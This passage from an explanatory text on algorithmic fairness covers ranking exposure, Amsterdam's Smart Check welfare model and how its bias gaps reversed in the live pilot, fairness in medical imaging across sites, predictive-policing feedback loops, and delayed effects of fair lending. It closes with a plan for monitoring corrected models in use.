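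Women cost more to reach than men in the single-gender campaigns, so equal budgets produced unequal audiences. If 1,000 views cost $20 among women and $16 among men, an advertiser needs to spend $200 on women and $160 on men to get 10,000 views from each. Prices change, so the advertiser must keep adjusting the split. Narrower targeting also raised the cost per view, which means fewer views for a public agency with a fixed budget.

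### Sharing attention in a ranking

Search results and lists of job candidates allocate attention by position. Exposure is the amount of attention a position is likely to receive, and a common approximation gives each rank a weight of

1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first five weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Suppose a recruitment site ranks three candidates from group A, with relevance scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, above two from group B, with scores of 0.79 and 0.78. Group A's average exposure is (1 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3 = 0.71, and group B's is (0.43 + 0.39)/2 = 0.41. Group A's average relevance is only about 3% higher than group B's, but it gets 74% more exposure per candidate.

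One remedy is a quota in the top results. Another is to show recruiters different rankings, chosen at random, so that each group's average exposure is proportional to its average relevance. In this example, the site can do this by showing the original order 58% of the time and putting B's two candidates first the other 42%, which gives an average exposure of 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B.

The last column below shows how much each method reduces the total of relevance × exposure.

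| Method | A's average exposure | B's average exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by relevance | 0.71 | 0.41 | None |
| At least one from B in the top three | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.03% |
| At least one from B in the top two | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.14% |
| Random mixture of two rankings | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.4% |

With more candidates, an optimisation model can set the probability that each person appears in each position, then convert those probabilities into a set of rankings to draw from.

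A quota gives every recruiter the same list and controls who appears above a cut-off, but it does not control how much attention each group receives. Even with one of B's candidates in the top three, A gets 55% more exposure per person. A quota is the better choice when recruiters read only the first few names. It is also better when a list is used only once, because random rankings equalise exposure only over many searches. For a single vacancy, B's candidates would still have a 58% chance of appearing at the bottom.

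Proportional exposure also depends on the relevance scores, so if those scores are too low for group B, sharing attention in proportion to them preserves part of the error. The position weights are also an assumption, and the site should check them against what recruiters open. Since both methods use group membership to reorder people, an American recruitment site would face much the same legal risk as with separate thresholds.

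## Checking a corrected model in use

A correction that works on test data can fail when the model is used on new people. Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is an unusually well-documented example. The city measured the mistakes made by its caseworkers, a first model and a corrected model, then tried the corrected model on real applicants and let journalists examine the results.

### How Amsterdam built and corrected Smart Check

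When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that a city adviser gave the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

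The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The city left out nationality, postcodes, gender and age, and trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations.

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In a "pre-pilot", it ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model.

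| Who or what flagged the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, much as before |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city corrected the model with a form of reweighing. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This almost removed the nationality gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model, which already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, now did so by a wider margin. In internal tests, the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

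The live pilot, in mid-2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The nationality and gender gaps both reversed. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November.

The city's public description of Smart Check is out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as "out of use" but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

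### What the pilot can and cannot explain

Investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. This difference changes the probability that a threshold of 0.56 represents. If half the training cases were positive and the scores were accurate for them, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. In a population where only 7% of cases are positive, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

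This supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low, and it could explain the extra flags. It does not explain why the nationality gap reversed. The share of a group that a model wrongly flags is

false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If the correction had equalised the share of applicants wrongly flagged at 15% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37.5% for non-Dutch ones, given the base rates of 47% and 60% implied by the first model's results. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. In the pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants than of non-Dutch ones.

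The city may have overcorrected for nationality. Overcorrection is a less convincing explanation for the gap between men and women, because the city did not reweight by sex and the correction had barely changed that gap. Something else probably changed between the two tests, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged them. The labels were partly subjective, and staff may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

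The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, the same relative difference, the interval would run from 0.3 to 8.5 points and just exclude zero.

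Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for each stage, broken down by sex, nationality, age and parenthood. These show how large each gap was, but not whether the applicants or the reviewers' standards had changed, or how the model treated people who belong to more than one group, such as women with a migration background. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' code itself and returned the results, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

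To distinguish between these explanations, the city could have mixed applications from the pre-pilot and the pilot and asked the same reviewers to judge them all, without telling them when each one arrived or whether the model had flagged it. If the reversal had disappeared, a change in standards would have been the likely cause.

### Whether the city should have stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because he would have found it hard to justify a model with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The extra time would have made it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2% with 80% probability takes about 3,200 people in each group, and another year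 at the pilot's pace would probably have provided them.

Beyond the results, critics had two objections that a larger sample would not answer. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, had called for an end to the experiment. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that a government may legitimately use past behaviour to judge what people will do next.

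Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whose mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. This is a good argument against treating the old process as neutral, but a weaker one for keeping the model, which showed the same pattern in the pilot and did not find mistakes much more efficiently than caseworkers did.

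Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, thinks such models could work in some cases if governments handle them well. But in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she questions whether they are worth the expense and suggests preventing fraud might be a better use of the money. Amsterdam estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants.

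### Moving to a new population

Medical imaging provides stronger evidence that a fairness correction may not carry over to new people, because researchers can test the same model on large datasets from several hospitals. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some with corrections such as adversarial training, and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States.

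Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute studied, models with smaller gaps in error rates between demographic groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the relationship between the gaps in Boston and those elsewhere was only weakly positive.

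One model, trained on Californian X-rays, predicted whether a patient was free of disease, so a false positive meant telling a sick person that they were healthy. In California, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A hospital that checked only the gap would have missed that the model had become worse for both sexes.

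On average, models whose internal representations contained less demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites. Selecting models on this basis worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This is only a rule of thumb, so a hospital would still have to test the model on its own patients.

Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign of demographic bias. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* tested models for intensive care patients across American hospitals and found that racial gaps in performance did not vary between hospitals the way accuracy did.

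### Feedback loops

A model can also change the data that its owner later uses to check it. In predictive policing, police patrol where a model predicts crime, so they record more crime there. Ensign and colleagues analysed this problem in *Runaway feedback loops in predictive policing* (2017).

In a small simulation, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The police send out 100 patrols a week, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. The table shows A's share of all recorded crime under three rules.

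| Rule for sending patrols | Start | After 1 week | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80 to the district with more recorded crime, 20 to the other | 60% | 70% | 77% | 78% |
| In proportion to crimes recorded per patrol | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% |

The first rule preserves the original error forever, and the second magnifies it. A validator might not notice, because the model's predictions match the crime records. Under the second rule, the model predicts that most crime will occur in A, and most recorded crime does.

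The loop can start even without biased records. Suppose two identical districts, A and B, each begin with one recorded crime, and the police choose where to send each new patrol at random, with probabilities equal to the districts' shares of recorded crime. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

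The third rule works because it accounts for how hard the police looked. Real patrols differ in what they find, so it is safer to send some to randomly chosen places. The same applies to checks on welfare claims and tax returns.

### Delayed effects on the people a correction favours

Decisions can also change people's circumstances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what happens to credit scores after a bank corrects its lending. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If the chance of repayment is ρ, the expected change is

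75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A borrower's credit score is expected to rise only if ρ, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when ρ is 80%. Because this is above two-thirds, a bank that cares only about profit will lend only to people whose scores are expected to rise. If it must approve equal shares of two groups, it may also lend to people whose scores are expected to fall.

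In this invented example, a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 40 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. The bank always lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Expected change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10 (the bank's most profitable choice) | +5.25 |
| 30 | +6.75 |
| 50 | −0.75 |
| 70 | −8.25 |

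Some extra lending helps the group, but too much leaves it worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equalising approval rates lowered the average score of Black people, but equalising true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was more cautious and neither correction lowered the average.

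These results depend on the researchers' own choice of 75 and 150 points, on following people through only one round of lending, and on the assumption that being refused a loan does not change a score. The researchers also showed that equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating how often the disadvantaged group repays.

The long-term effects can also favour correction. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies conditions under which a fairer policy eventually costs the lender no more than a less fair one, and possibly less. This can happen if loans to borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group make them better customers than refusals would have. The result is easiest to achieve when the policy raises the worse-off group's approval rate without lowering the other group's, and harder when the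 policy levels down.

They also found that judging a policy by its later accuracy can be misleading, because accuracy can improve when applicants have become less creditworthy and so are easier to reject correctly. A lender should therefore track what happens to borrowers, including their later scores and debts, as well as its own errors.

### A monitoring plan

A corrected model is best tested first on real applications, with staff making their decisions without seeing its scores. Amsterdam's pre-pilot did this only in part, because it used older applications. A trial of the corrected model on current applications might have revealed the reversed gaps before they could affect anyone.

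**A corrected model should be compared with caseworkers on the same applications.** The caseworkers should judge the applications independently, and a reviewer who does not know whether a caseworker or the model flagged each one should decide which flags were right. Accounts conflict on whether Amsterdam's pilot kept human screening alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

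**Checking a random sample of the people the model did not flag lets reviewers estimate how many it missed.** Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and reviewers confirm problems in 400 of them. They also check 500 of the other 9,000 at random and find problems in 25. Each sampled application represents 18 unflagged ones, so the model missed about 25 × 18 = 450. Its true positive rate is 400/850 = 47%, with a range of roughly 39% to 59% because the sample is small. Its false positive rate is 600/9,150 = 6.6%.

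The sample should include enough people from each group to measure these rates separately. Most people sampled will have done nothing wrong, so reviewers should begin with the documents they already have and avoid home visits. Random checks also provide better labels for retraining, as long as the developer weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection.

Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals continuously monitor both overall and group performance. Monitoring reports should give every group's rates with uncertainty intervals. They should also show whether the mix of applicants or the base rates have changed, since either can alter a gap between groups even if the model stays the same.

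**Set alarm limits in advance.** Testing every month raises the same problem as testing many groups. With no real gap, twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring a gap of three standard errors, instead of about two, reduces this to 3%. The stricter limit is slower to detect small problems, so the validator should also examine several months' data together. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limits might be:

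| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is within 5 points of zero | Continue |
| The interval extends beyond 5 points | Collect more cases by a fixed date, without adding new uses |
| The gap exceeds 5 points by at least three standard errors | Suspend the model and investigate |

An organisation cannot tell from an alarm alone whether a gap between groups is justified. Weerts concludes in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that fairness measures are not enough to decide this, and the institute advises organisations to involve at least a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the field.

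**Organisations should write the rule for stopping a model before they launch it.** The rule should specify who can switch the model off, how many cases can pass before an inconclusive result counts as a failure, and what benefit the model must deliver. Amsterdam, for example, could have decided to stop its pilot if the model flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding problems in a clearly larger share of them. The pilot would have failed that test even if both reversed gaps were due to chance.

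The rule should also specify what will replace the model, and the replacement needs the same checks. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers and promised a report on human bias in its welfare process. By June 2025, when the Pulitzer Center published its account, the city had postponed the report several times.
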